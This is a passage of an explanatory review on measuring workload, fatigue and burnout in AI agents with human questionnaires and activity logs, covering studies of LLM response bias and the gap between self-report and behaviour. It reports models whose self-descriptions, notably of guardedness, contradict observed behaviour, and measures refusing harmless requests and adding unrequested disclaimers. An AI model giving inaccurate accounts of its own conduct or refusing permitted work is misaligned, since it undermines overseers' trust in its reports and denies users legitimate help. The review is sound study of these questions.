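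This is a good account of that driver but a poor general rule, unless researchers say in advance which measures should diverge and when. Otherwise, both agreement and disagreement would count as evidence for the measures.

If prediction is what justifies the NASA-TLX, its predictions need to be checked. In Babaei and colleagues' experiment, 98 people typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and they pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Some had one second per group and others had half a second. The faster version was harder, and people needed 11.8 steps per character instead of 5.6. But the average NASA-TLX score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores on a rival questionnaire, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, also didn't distinguish the two versions.

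The two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, although both are supposed to measure mental workload. Each had acceptable internal consistency, with alphas of 0.74 for the NASA-TLX and 0.81 for the other, but they didn't measure the same thing. Babaei and colleagues conclude that workload may be no more than a summary of what a given scale measures. They also found, in the scales' favor, that doing a much harder memory task first hardly changed people's ratings of the typing task.

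The result on difficulty is weaker than it looks, partly because each person tried only one typing speed. De Waard and Lewis-Evans had warned that ratings without an absolute reference can be compared only when they come from the same people. The two conditions also produced text at nearly the same rate, since 11.8 steps at half a second each take 5.9 seconds in the hard condition and 5.6 steps at one second each take 5.6 seconds in the easy one. Participants in the hard condition missed more letters, but perhaps they didn't experience much more workload. Without another measure of workload, nobody can tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or the experiment didn't create one.

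De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, raise a different objection. Textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, yet three of the six NASA-TLX items ask about demands, one about effort and one about performance. Most of the questionnaire therefore asks about things that textbooks separate from workload. In reply, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, accuse them of cherry-picking and of ignoring research on how different measures capture different aspects of people's responses to workload. Endsley and Sasangohar cite that research but don't give its results, and their own figures are for situation awareness, a separate construct.

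A better defense is that an index can consist of things that differ from what it summarizes. A cost-of-living index combines rents and food prices, none of which is itself the cost of living. But someone has to choose the parts of such an index and their weights, and nobody can tell from a change in the total alone which part changed. The demand items also measure likely causes of workload rather than its effects, as does the share of the window in use in the made-up figure w. This is fine for an index, but it makes the NASA-TLX a poor model for anyone who wants to detect an internal condition.

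### The folk-model dispute

A more basic criticism of situation awareness, trust in automation and workload is that they are everyday explanations presented as science. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make this case in *Human factors and folk models*, using the example of complacency, which researchers blame when people supervising an automatic system fail to notice a problem. They argue that such folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, cannot be falsified, and are soon applied to situations they were never meant for.

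Suppose an investigator concludes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and her only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Her explanation can't be proved wrong or help anyone predict the next missed warning. The same problem arises when a developer says that an agent skipped a check because it was overloaded, and the only evidence of overload is the skipped check.

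Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports situation awareness, workload and trust. They argue that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and ratings, and that all three are distinct from performance. The distinction from performance matters most because it lets the investigator avoid circular reasoning. If she had measured workload before the warning, she might have found that the crew had plenty of spare capacity. They also say that only particular claims about workload can be true or false, so it makes no sense to ask whether workload itself is falsifiable.

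Dekker and Hollnagel seem right about the explanations people give after an accident, and Parasuraman and colleagues seem right about the predictions people make beforehand. The typing experiment shows that a prediction about workload can turn out to be wrong. But the fact that the constructs can be measured in several ways is a weaker defense than it was in 2008, because Matthews and colleagues have since described how often the different measures disagree.

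The charge of overgeneralizing is harder to settle. NASA developed its questionnaire for aviation, but the 550 studies that Hart surveyed also cover drivers, surgeons and cell phone users. Hart doesn't object to this wider use, but she insists that anyone who changes the scales must establish the new version's validity, sensitivity and reliability before using it. That requirement would apply to a version for agents that omits the item on physical demand.

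Dekker and Hollnagel's remedy is to pay less attention to inferred mental states and more to the characteristics of performance. For an agent, that could mean reporting how often it skips a required check after 40 failed calls, without mentioning overload. Such a report is clear and easy to verify. But performance figures provide no warning while performance is still good, and early warning was the main reason for measuring workload.

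### Arousal and the inverted U

In an experiment on mice published in 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson studied neither arousal nor performance at work. Yet their names are usually attached to the well-known curve that shows performance rising with arousal, reaching a peak and falling again.

Yerkes and Dodson had each mouse choose between a white and a black passage, and gave it an electric shock if it entered the black one. They varied the shock strength and counted how many trials a mouse needed before it chose correctly for three days in a row. They also changed the lighting to make the passages easier or harder to tell apart. When the passages were easy to tell apart, mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When they were harder to tell apart, mice learned fastest at an intermediate strength, which was lower for the hardest version. So the famous inverted-U curve appeared in only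 some of the conditions, and only a few mice were tested at each shock strength.

By the 1950s, psychologists had begun to describe the mouse results in terms of drive, motivation or arousal instead of shock strength, and performance in general instead of speed of learning. The experiments can't justify either change, because a stronger shock is more painful and frightening as well as more arousing, and an animal that learns slowly may still perform well once it has learned.

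Researchers have since applied the curve to workload. Babaei and colleagues report that most HCI publications that measure workload assume performance is best at a moderate level, but they caution that doing badly can itself make people feel more loaded, so a correlation between high workload and poor performance doesn't show which came first. People also change their strategy or try harder when demands rise, and two tasks can interfere with each other at moderate workload because both need the same resource, such as vision.

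The deeper problem is that the curve fits almost any result unless someone has said where the peak is. A researcher might test people in a quiet room and in a noisy one. If they do better with noise, they were below their best level of arousal in the quiet room. If they do worse, the noise took them past it. If there is no difference, the two rooms must be on opposite sides of the peak. Results from three levels of noise contradict the curve only if people do worst at the middle level. Even then, a defender of the curve could say that noise doesn't raise arousal steadily.

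A real test of the inverted U would need an independent measure of arousal, at least three levels of it, and a prediction of where the peak will be. Arousal is hard to measure because, as Matthews and colleagues point out, people differ in which bodily signals respond to demand. The inverted U may well describe some tasks, and people predictably do badly when half asleep or terrified. Some now claim that it holds for agents too, but it isn't an established law that developers can apply even to people.

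### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. It has the weakest support of the ideas discussed here, although it seems like the obvious model for an agent whose performance declines over a long job.

In the best-known experiment, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh cookies. Some were allowed to eat the sweets, while others could eat only radishes. All then tried to solve puzzles that had no solution. The radish group gave up after about eight minutes and the others after about 19. Many similar experiments followed, and a 2010 meta-analysis of nearly 200 tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

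Published experiments can give a misleading average if researchers don't publish the failures. To avoid this, Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on 2,141 people, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. Participants first did an easy or a hard version of a task in which they looked for the letter "e" in words, then took a test of how well they could ignore distracting information. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with no effect.

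Baumeister reasonably objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete people because it didn't make them override an established habit. Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked on the theory with him, then led a second project with different tasks. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, it found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

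The replications don't rule out a larger effect from longer or more demanding tasks, so defenders can still argue for one. They also don't show that mental fatigue is unreal. The nurses in Thompson's study had worked 12-hour shifts, not spent a few minutes looking for letters. But participants in the 2016 project rated the hard version as more effortful, even though they did no worse afterwards. A measure of felt effort can therefore be accurate about the task somebody has just finished but a poor predictor of how they will do on the next one, which is what a scheduler needs to know.

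### Burnout and engagement

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that a person has not successfully managed. Its three parts are exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

This definition includes a cause. An exhausted nurse has burnout only if the exhaustion comes from work, and the standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, includes an item about feeling emotionally drained "from my work". Respondents must therefore both report a feeling and identify its source. It is unclear how a nurse who also has a new baby at home could tell whether the exhaustion comes from work.

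Researchers also disagree about when the three parts count as burnout. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues (2018) reviewed 182 studies of physicians and found at least 142 different definitions of burnout. Estimates of how many physicians were burned out ranged from 0 to about 80 percent. A hospital's reported burnout rate of 40 percent therefore means little unless the hospital also explains which definition it used.

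Burnout's overlap with depression is a more serious problem. Renzo Bianchi and colleagues (2021) combined 14 samples with 12,417 people and found that exhaustion was more closely related to depressive symptoms than to either of the other two parts of burnout. If burnout were a distinct syndrome, its parts should be more closely related to each other than to depression. Those who consider it distinct can cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found an average correlation of only about 0.52 between burnout and depression. But measurement error lowers correlations, and total burnout scores include the two parts that are less like depression. The evidence for treating exhaustion at work as a separate condition is therefore fairly weak, though the questionnaires may still help a hospital find wards where many staff are struggling.

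Engagement has a similar problem, because its vigor and dedication look a lot like the absence of exhaustion and cynicism. When Michael Cole and colleagues (2012) combined the existing studies and took burnout into account, the links between engagement and other outcomes shrank considerably. Schaufeli found that three engagement items can stand in for nine, which makes the questionnaire quicker to complete but doesn't show whether engagement is more than low burnout.

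The job demands-resources model is meant to explain the causes of both. Demands are the aspects of a job that require sustained effort, such as time pressure or difficult patients, and too many of them lead to exhaustion. Resources, such as feedback, support and control over one's work, help people reach their goals or reduce the strain of demands. They lead to engagement, and people who lack them withdraw from their jobs. Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues introduced the model in 2001 with a study of 374 employees in three kinds of occupation. They used outside observers' ratings of working conditions as well as the employees' own, because an exhausted person may describe any job as demanding.

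Studies that follow people over time broadly support the model but complicate its account of causes. Christina Guthier and colleagues (2020) combined 48 such studies, with 26,319 participants, and found that burnout predicted later job stressors more strongly than stressors predicted later burnout. Exhausted people may fall behind and so add to their own pressure, or they may see their jobs more negatively. The model is also very flexible. A strict deadline could be a demand because it takes effort to meet, or a resource because it makes the goal clear, and a researcher who decides which after seeing the results will always find that the model fits.

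### What a borrower can rely on

Workload ratings are the safest of these to learn from. They usually rise when the same person does a harder version of the same task, and the separate scales can help show why. Researchers can apply this design to software agents by comparing an agent with itself on similar tasks and recording each source of difficulty separately. The evidence doesn't support copying the scale's levels, using any fixed threshold, or comparing respondents who may use the scale differently.

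The job demands-resources model is useful mainly as a checklist of conditions. A developer can observe and change unclear instructions, time limits and missing tools without deciding whether an agent has any inner states. The model's account of how those conditions lead to exhaustion is based on people who get tired over months, and an agent that loses its context at every reset has nothing comparable.

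Burnout and engagement scores are less suitable. Even in people, it isn't clear where burnout ends and depression begins, or whether engagement is much more than low burnout, so a high score from an agent would be ambiguous even apart from the question of what agents are. The inverted U is worth borrowing only as a hypothesis, and only if the person testing it says in advance where the peak should be. The theory of ego depletion can't currently explain even the human case, so a developer whose agent gets worse over a long job should look for the cause in the agent.

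## Giving agents questionnaires and rating scales

The quickest way to look for a state in an agent is to ask the agent about it. A developer can paste the six NASA-TLX scales into the context window after a task, and most current models will return six plausible numbers. They would do this even if the numbers didn't reflect any state in the agent, so the developer has to test the scale before relying on it. Researchers have mostly tested questionnaires about personality, attitudes and risk-taking, not work scales, but much the same things can go wrong with both.

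### How to test a scale on a model

Each part of the test rules out an uninteresting explanation for the answers. One such explanation is that the model is matching its earlier answers, which it can do when all the items are in one conversation. This makes the scale look more consistent than it is. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this by presenting each item in a fresh conversation.

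A fresh conversation can't be used to measure a state, though, because it contains none of the work that might have caused the state. A developer who wants to measure an agent's state at step 200 should put each questionnaire item to a separate copy of the agent that has been given the text up to that step.

A model may also answer the same item differently each time because its answers are sampled. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put every item to each model 30 times and averaged the answers. Meyer and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. That makes results easier to reproduce but hides how close the choice between answers was. A model with a 51 percent chance of answering 4 and a 49 percent chance of answering 3 will answer 4 every time.

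Giving the same model a questionnaire repeatedly is not equivalent to adding respondents. If answers from the same model correlate at ρ and each model answers n times, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent answers. For 25 models, 30 runs and a ρ of 0.9, this factor is 27.1, so the 750 answers are equivalent to about 28 independent ones. Repeats also soon stop helping. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

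Varying the question is usually better. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, then changed the tests in ways that shouldn't matter. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options, so that "strongly agree" came first, made the models much less consistent. Only 19 percent of one small model's answers to the sexism test stayed the same, while random answers on a five-point scale would match 20 percent of the time. Even replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt changed some answers.

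Some models are also biased toward a particular label. Didenko and colleagues describe a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with correct answers spread evenly across the four letters, in which an older model chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. The usual remedy is to ask each item with its options in every order and average the results.

The remaining checks concern what the answers mean. Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If four items are supposed to measure exhaustion and four cynicism, the items should fall into those two groups. Items worded in opposite directions show whether the model responds to the content at all. The scores should also agree with the model's behavior, measured separately from its self-reports.

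### Response bias in 56 models

Reversed items turn out to matter more than most people who give questionnaires to models have assumed. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 instruments, each of them a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality inventory and 24 from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. For comparison, they had answers from 20,993 people to the personality items and from 1,507 people to the rest. They describe an answer x as

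x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The sign k is +1 for a forward item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". The term b is the response bias toward one end of the scale, and ε is noise.

On a forward item, this comes to θ + b + ε, and on a reversed item to 2m − θ + b + ε. A higher trait level therefore pushes the two answers apart, while bias pushes both the same way. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R is the average answer to the reversed ones, before any rescoring, the estimates are

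θ = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

b = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

On an invented exhaustion scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a model averages 4.2 on items like "I feel exhausted" and 4.0 on items like "I have plenty of energy". Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 4.0) ÷ 2 = 3.1, barely above the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 4.0) ÷ 2 − 3 = 1.1. A person who averages 4.2 and 1.8 on the same items has a trait estimate of 4.2 and a bias of 0. On the forward items alone, the two would look equally exhausted.

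Among people, F and R should be negatively correlated, because worriers agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other. Across the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. A correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 of the variance that trait and bias produce together. Bias therefore explained 9–16 percent of this variance between people and 81–90 percent between models. For neuroticism, the figures were 9 and 84 percent.

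Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive without them. A more serious objection is that these percentages compare two sources of variance. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally agreeable, bias would explain every difference between them, however agreeable they were. But the agreeableness estimates should then have clustered at a high level. Instead, the estimates for every trait clustered near the midpoint, as one would expect if the models' answers mostly did not depend on the items' content.

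Some models leaned toward the low end of the scale and others toward the high end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of instrument, so repeating the questionnaire wouldn't reveal it. The choice tasks had the same problem. A model that tends to choose the option labeled B will seem risk-seeking if B is always the risky option.

More capable models show less response bias. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the study, had an average absolute bias of 0.23 across the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Bias correlated only weakly with the number of weights (−0.14 to −0.25), and these correlations could easily be chance. Meyer and colleagues ran the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so later models may well be less biased. Anyone using a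 newer model can check with a few dozen reversed items.

Most important for anyone choosing a work scale, the models' answers looked less consistent the more reversed items an instrument had (a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally be excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. In people, the relationship was much weaker (−0.41), and consistency remained well above zero on balanced instruments.

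A model that tends to pick high numbers gives high answers to every forward item, so those items correlate. After rescoring, its high answers to reversed items become low ones, and the correlation cancels out. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern with all ten prompting methods they tried. Leaving out reversed items that contained a "not" hardly changed the results for personality, although models sometimes mishandle negation.

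### Work scales without reversed items

Several of the best-known work scales would not reveal such a bias. The usual NASA-TLX has no reversed item, because even on its performance scale a high mark adds to the workload score. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) uses a version in which a higher performance rating means better performance, so one of the six scales runs the other way.

The nine-item engagement questionnaire contains only positive statements, and the exhaustion items of the Maslach Burnout Inventory are all negative. Some scales for states are balanced, such as the state anxiety scale described in *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health of Chinese Residents*, which has ten items on negative feelings and ten on positive ones. The table shows the result each scale would give for a respondent who chooses the highest rating for every item without reading it.

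| Scale | Items that run the other way | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, usual version | 0 of 6 | 100 |
| NASA-TLX with performance from poor to good | 1 of 6 | 83 |
| Nine-item engagement questionnaire | 0 of 9 | 100 |
| Exhaustion items of the Maslach Burnout Inventory | 0 of 9 | 100 |
| The three made-up fatigue items for nurses | 1 of 3 | 67 |
| State anxiety scale | 10 of 20 | 50 |

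Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk instruments, so it is an inference that models would show the same bias on these scales. They found more bias on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality ones (0.30), and suggest that models may have seen more about personality tests in their training data. The NASA-TLX is also widely documented, so the bias could be smaller there. Still, a high alpha on a one-directional scale is not evidence that the scale works for agents. On such instruments, the models in the study produced an average correlation of 0.61 between items. With nine forward items, that gives an alpha of 0.93, even if bias caused all of the correlation.

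A developer who wants to use one of these scales anyway can write an opposite for each item, such as "I had plenty of capacity to spare" for mental demand. This creates a new scale, which the developer would have to check in people too before comparing agents with them. Meyer and colleagues also suggest flipping the answer scale for half of the items, which would take less work, but they haven't tested it. Flipping it for every item didn't remove the problem.

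### Consistent answers that don't match behavior

Perhaps models do badly on human questionnaires because the items are about things like parties and worries. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The items avoided feelings and used phrases like "I tend to". Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered them.

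The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same groups appeared in both halves of the data, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93. Most of the scales mixed regular and reversed items, but boldness and verbosity kept few reversed ones, so response bias could be inflating their consistency.

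Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low correlation, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness, where people's ratings were the most reliable but correlated −0.14 with the models' own. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

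Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71 percent of the highest correlation possible given the noise in both measures. In people, self-ratings and observers' ratings agree best about traits that, like verbosity, are easy to see and that nobody feels strongly about. Guardedness is also easy to see, but developers train models to be careful, and a model may learn to describe itself as careful regardless of how it behaves. This is a reasonable guess, but Contreras didn't test it.

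The exception is also fragile. With only 25 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12), so it seems to reflect disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers more than length. The verbosity group largely disappeared when Contreras left out the four OpenAI models. Even if the result holds up, it suggests self-reports work best for behavior that a program could count in the log.

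Contreras also had three language models rate the responses. On responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with these automatic ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behavior. A developer who checks an agent's self-report against another model's ratings could therefore find stronger agreement than a check against people's ratings would show.

Jung and colleagues found a similar gap on tests of attitudes. The scores related to one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. These relations supplied part of the network Cronbach and Meehl described. But when the models wrote reference letters for men and women, or recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, those with the lowest sexism or racism scores tended to show more sexism or racism. Scores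 on the morality test were weakly or negatively related to the advice the models gave.

This is probably because a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each attitude, so some of the mismatch may be due to the task. The safety training explanation would also apply to work scales if developers have trained a model in how to talk about its own feelings.

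### The best results for questionnaires

Some studies have had much better results. In one that Contreras describes, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, scores on different measures of the same trait correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90. When the researchers told a model to be extraverted, it also wrote like an extravert in later text. To get enough variation, they put descriptions of invented people into the prompts. Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which descriptions the researchers chose. The scores may simply reflect what the prompt told the model to be.

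That would still be of some use for measuring states, because an agent's state also has to come from text in its context window. But a prompt describing an extravert shows the model exactly how to answer questions about extraversion, which forty error messages don't do for questions about exhaustion.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They thought earlier studies had asked the wrong questions, since broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly even in people. They instead asked 11 models about their intentions for a specific task, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", and then gave them the task. They also correlated the stated intentions with the models' actions within each model, across about 54 variations in settings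 and wording, which is closer to what measuring states requires.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behavior about as well as people's stated intentions do. The average correlation was 0.40 over three tasks, while personality scores predicted almost nothing. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59: models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected this from similar results in people and left the task out of the average, which would have been 0.25 with it included.

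The results were worse when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to other people's opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the collapse in the second row to priming. A model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to adopt that policy, so the questionnaire changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. Giving the models invented personalities made their answers more consistent across conversations, but their behavior still didn't match their answers.

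This is a problem for anyone who wants to question an agent in the middle of a job. Asking how carefully it will check the next file may make it check more carefully, which could be useful but would distort the measurement. The solution is to copy the agent, question one copy and give the next task to the other. The separate conversations in the study don't show whether this would work, because they shared only settings and instructions, while two copies of an agent at step 200 would also share the whole history of the job.

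### When measurement invariance is required

Suppose the answers from such copies did predict behavior. The developer still couldn't look up an agent's score in a table of norms for nurses, because that requires measurement invariance. In the definition by William Meredith that Sühr and colleagues use, a set of answers X is invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the attribute ξ, where F is the distribution of the answers. Equally tired nurses and agents would then give the same spread of answers.

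The bias that Meyer and colleagues measured violates this condition because it shifts a model's expected answer to every item. If all models had the same bias, a developer could subtract it. But some are biased toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so each model needs its own correction, and even two models' scores may not be comparable.

Sühr and colleagues consider invariance necessary for any comparison of scores between populations, while Welzel and some other survey researchers find that too strict. Part of the disagreement goes away once we specify how the score will be used. As before, λ is an item's sensitivity to the attribute, and α is its starting level.

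| Use of the score | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Compare an agent's fatigue with nurses' fatigue | λ and α for each item, in agents and nurses |
| Compare how much fatigue rises in each | λ for each item, in agents and nurses |
| Compare an agent at step 200 with itself at step 1 | λ and α for each item, at both steps |
| Predict whether the agent will fail its next task | Nothing, but the prediction has to hold for new jobs |

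A scheduler needs only the last of these. Anyone who calls its score "fatigue" and means that as more than a label needs at least the third. Nurses are relevant only if someone wants to compare agents with them.

Testing for invariance is also hard because it requires a sample of respondents. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and treated the runs as a population. For the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the link with open-mindedness was 0.25, compared with 0.60 in people. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in answers that the trait explained, which was about 6 percent for GPT-4 and 36 percent for people.

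This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 100 runs may have contained no real differences in open-mindedness for the item to detect. They came from the same model with the same instructions, so they differed only because of sampling and because each run kept its earlier answers in its context window. Answers to 18 of the 60 items never varied, so those items had to be left out. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and note that other ways of creating variation also failed to show invariance. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual and did no factor analysis, because they didn't think anyone knew what a proper sample of models would be.

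### Differences between models and changes within a run

Meyer, Contreras and Jung each compared models with one another in fresh conversations. Their scores therefore describe traits, and studies of traits provide little evidence either way about whether one agent has changed since it started a job.

The relationship between two measures across individuals can have the opposite sign from the relationship within each individual. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but each typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Similarly, models that rate their workload highly might fail less often than other models, perhaps because they identify more of what a task requires, while each of them still fails more often when its own rating goes up.

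The formula for bias shows why a bad result between models needn't carry over. If an agent answers the same item at step 1 and at step 200, the difference between its answers is

x₂₀₀ − x₁ = k(θ₂₀₀ − θ₁) + (b₂₀₀ − b₁) + noise

A constant bias cancels out when we compare one model's scores over time. The scores could then accurately measure changes in that model, even if bias accounts for most of the difference between it and other models. The table continues the invented example of the model that scored 4.2 and 4.0.

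| | Forward items | Reversed items | Trait estimate, now a state | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Step 200, if the state has changed | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Step 200, if only the bias has changed | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The forward items rise by 0.4 in both cases, so the questionnaire still needs reversed items when an agent is compared only with itself. A long context window full of error messages could well change how a model uses a scale. A strong bias also leaves less room for change, since an agent that already answers 4.8 out of 5 can't go much higher.

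The experiment that compares 40 failed calls with 40 successful ones could also test a scale. Some copies of each agent would answer every item, asked in both directions and in several wordings, while other copies did the unrelated task with its required check. The scale would pass if its scores rose after the failures and also predicted which agents skipped the check. Some researchers have given agents attitude surveys after repetitive work, and they at least compared a model with itself under different conditions.

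A developer might learn nothing new even from a scale that passed. An agent can read in its context window that 40 calls failed and answer as a person would after such a day. So its scores should also predict skipped checks better than the number of failures does, which is the test of incremental validity. Another model should also rate the agent from the same log. If those ratings predict skipped checks just as well, the agent is probably describing the log, although only tests of introspection can show whether a model can report anything about itself beyond what the log contains.

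### Estimating a person's workload

Models are already fairly good at writing what a person would write. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) used agents to predict the workload that people would report, so that designers could compare versions of a website before recruiting anyone to try them. The agents filled in the NASA-TLX to forecast people's scores, not to report on themselves.

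The researchers had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did three versions of one task: an ordinary version, an "intrinsic" version in which the task itself was more complex, and an "extraneous" version with a needless burden, such as important details hidden in long blocks of text. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks under four sets of instructions, which told it either to play a human or to answer as an AI, and either to do the task first or only to read the materials.

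Agents forecast people's ratings best when they played a human and did the task. The correlation was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.834. Part of that correlation may be easy to achieve, because the calculation included all six scales and anyone can guess that writing to a chatbot involves little physical demand. The average scores out of 100 (the published totals divided by six) show how far apart people and agents still were.

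| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | Intrinsic | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| | Agent | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| | Agent | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| | Agent | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agent rated both altered versions harder than the ordinary one. But for the email and website tasks, it ranked the two altered versions in the opposite order from people, though the difference between people's ratings in the email task was small enough to be chance. Kuo and colleagues found the same reversal for emails with two other models. They conclude that agents can help compare a design with its earlier version, but not choose between two different changes.

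Results from the other sets of instructions suggest that the disagreement doesn't arise because walls of text are more work for the agent than for a person. In the email task, an agent that played a human but only read the materials rated the extraneous version 19 points above the intrinsic one, while an agent that also did the work rated it only three points higher. If the agent's own effort had caused the gap, the gap should have grown when the agent did the task.

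The agents' explanations show how easily someone could confuse a forecast with a self-report. One agent wrote, "I was blocked by a disabled 'Sign Up' button". This was true, because the agent had been using the website, but it wrote this while playing a human and estimating a human's workload. A reader who hadn't seen the instructions couldn't tell whether the accompanying rating described the agent, an imagined person or a mixture of the two.

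Researchers can check an agent's forecast of how hard people would find a task by asking people who have done it, but there is no obvious standard for checking the agent's rating of its own workload. To find out whether that rating is more than a forecast about people, researchers would need some tasks that are hard for people and easy for agents, and others that are easy for people and hard for agents. Reading 200 pages in a minute is an example of the first kind. If an agent did this without a mistake but still reported a very high workload, it would be describing what a person would have gone through.

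## Calculating a state from activity logs

A developer who doubts an agent's ratings of its own workload can calculate a figure from the log instead. The log already records every tool call, every error and how much of the context window is in use, so the calculation takes little extra work, and response bias can't distort it. But somebody still has to choose the formula, and they can't tell from the log alone whether it measures workload well.

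### The A2A-Psychology proposal

The status message with a workload of 0.38 comes from A2A-Psychology (2026), a public specification for calculating such figures. A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a protocol for messages between agents. Stephens, Bu and colleagues explain in *A2A Extensions* (2025) that developers can add their own functions to the protocol, so the name A2A-Psychology doesn't mean that anyone behind A2A endorses the psychology. The project is small, and a notice on its blog, Unratified, says that the language model Claude built the whole site under human direction. The specification is worth working through because anyone can check its formula, but it shows only what this one project proposes.

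Unratified's practical aim, to give an earlier warning that an agent is in trouble, is reasonable. A program that hands out work usually detects trouble from the agent's errors, which may have spread to other work by then. In Unratified, a small script updates some counters after each tool call. Every ten calls, another script turns the counters into scores for workload, emotional state, engagement and so on, which takes about 50 milliseconds and doesn't involve the language model. The stated reason for leaving out the model is that an agent assessing itself would add text to its context window and so worsen the condition it was assessing. Another good reason is Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that questions can change the behavior that follows them.

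The disclaimer about experience is also clear. Unratified states that the scores describe rates, ratios and thresholds, and that they imply nothing about what it is like to be the agent. For several constructs, it lists what an agent lacks, such as a body to regulate in the case of emotion. A scheduler that reads a reserve of 0.22 can send the next task elsewhere without a theory of consciousness. (The project does lean one way. Its working hypothesis is a theory by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that locates consciousness in a part of living cells that computers don't have.)

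Calling an agent "overwhelmed", or saying that it has little capacity left, predicts how it will perform. A disclaimer about feelings clarifies that these terms don't describe an experience, but it doesn't support the prediction.

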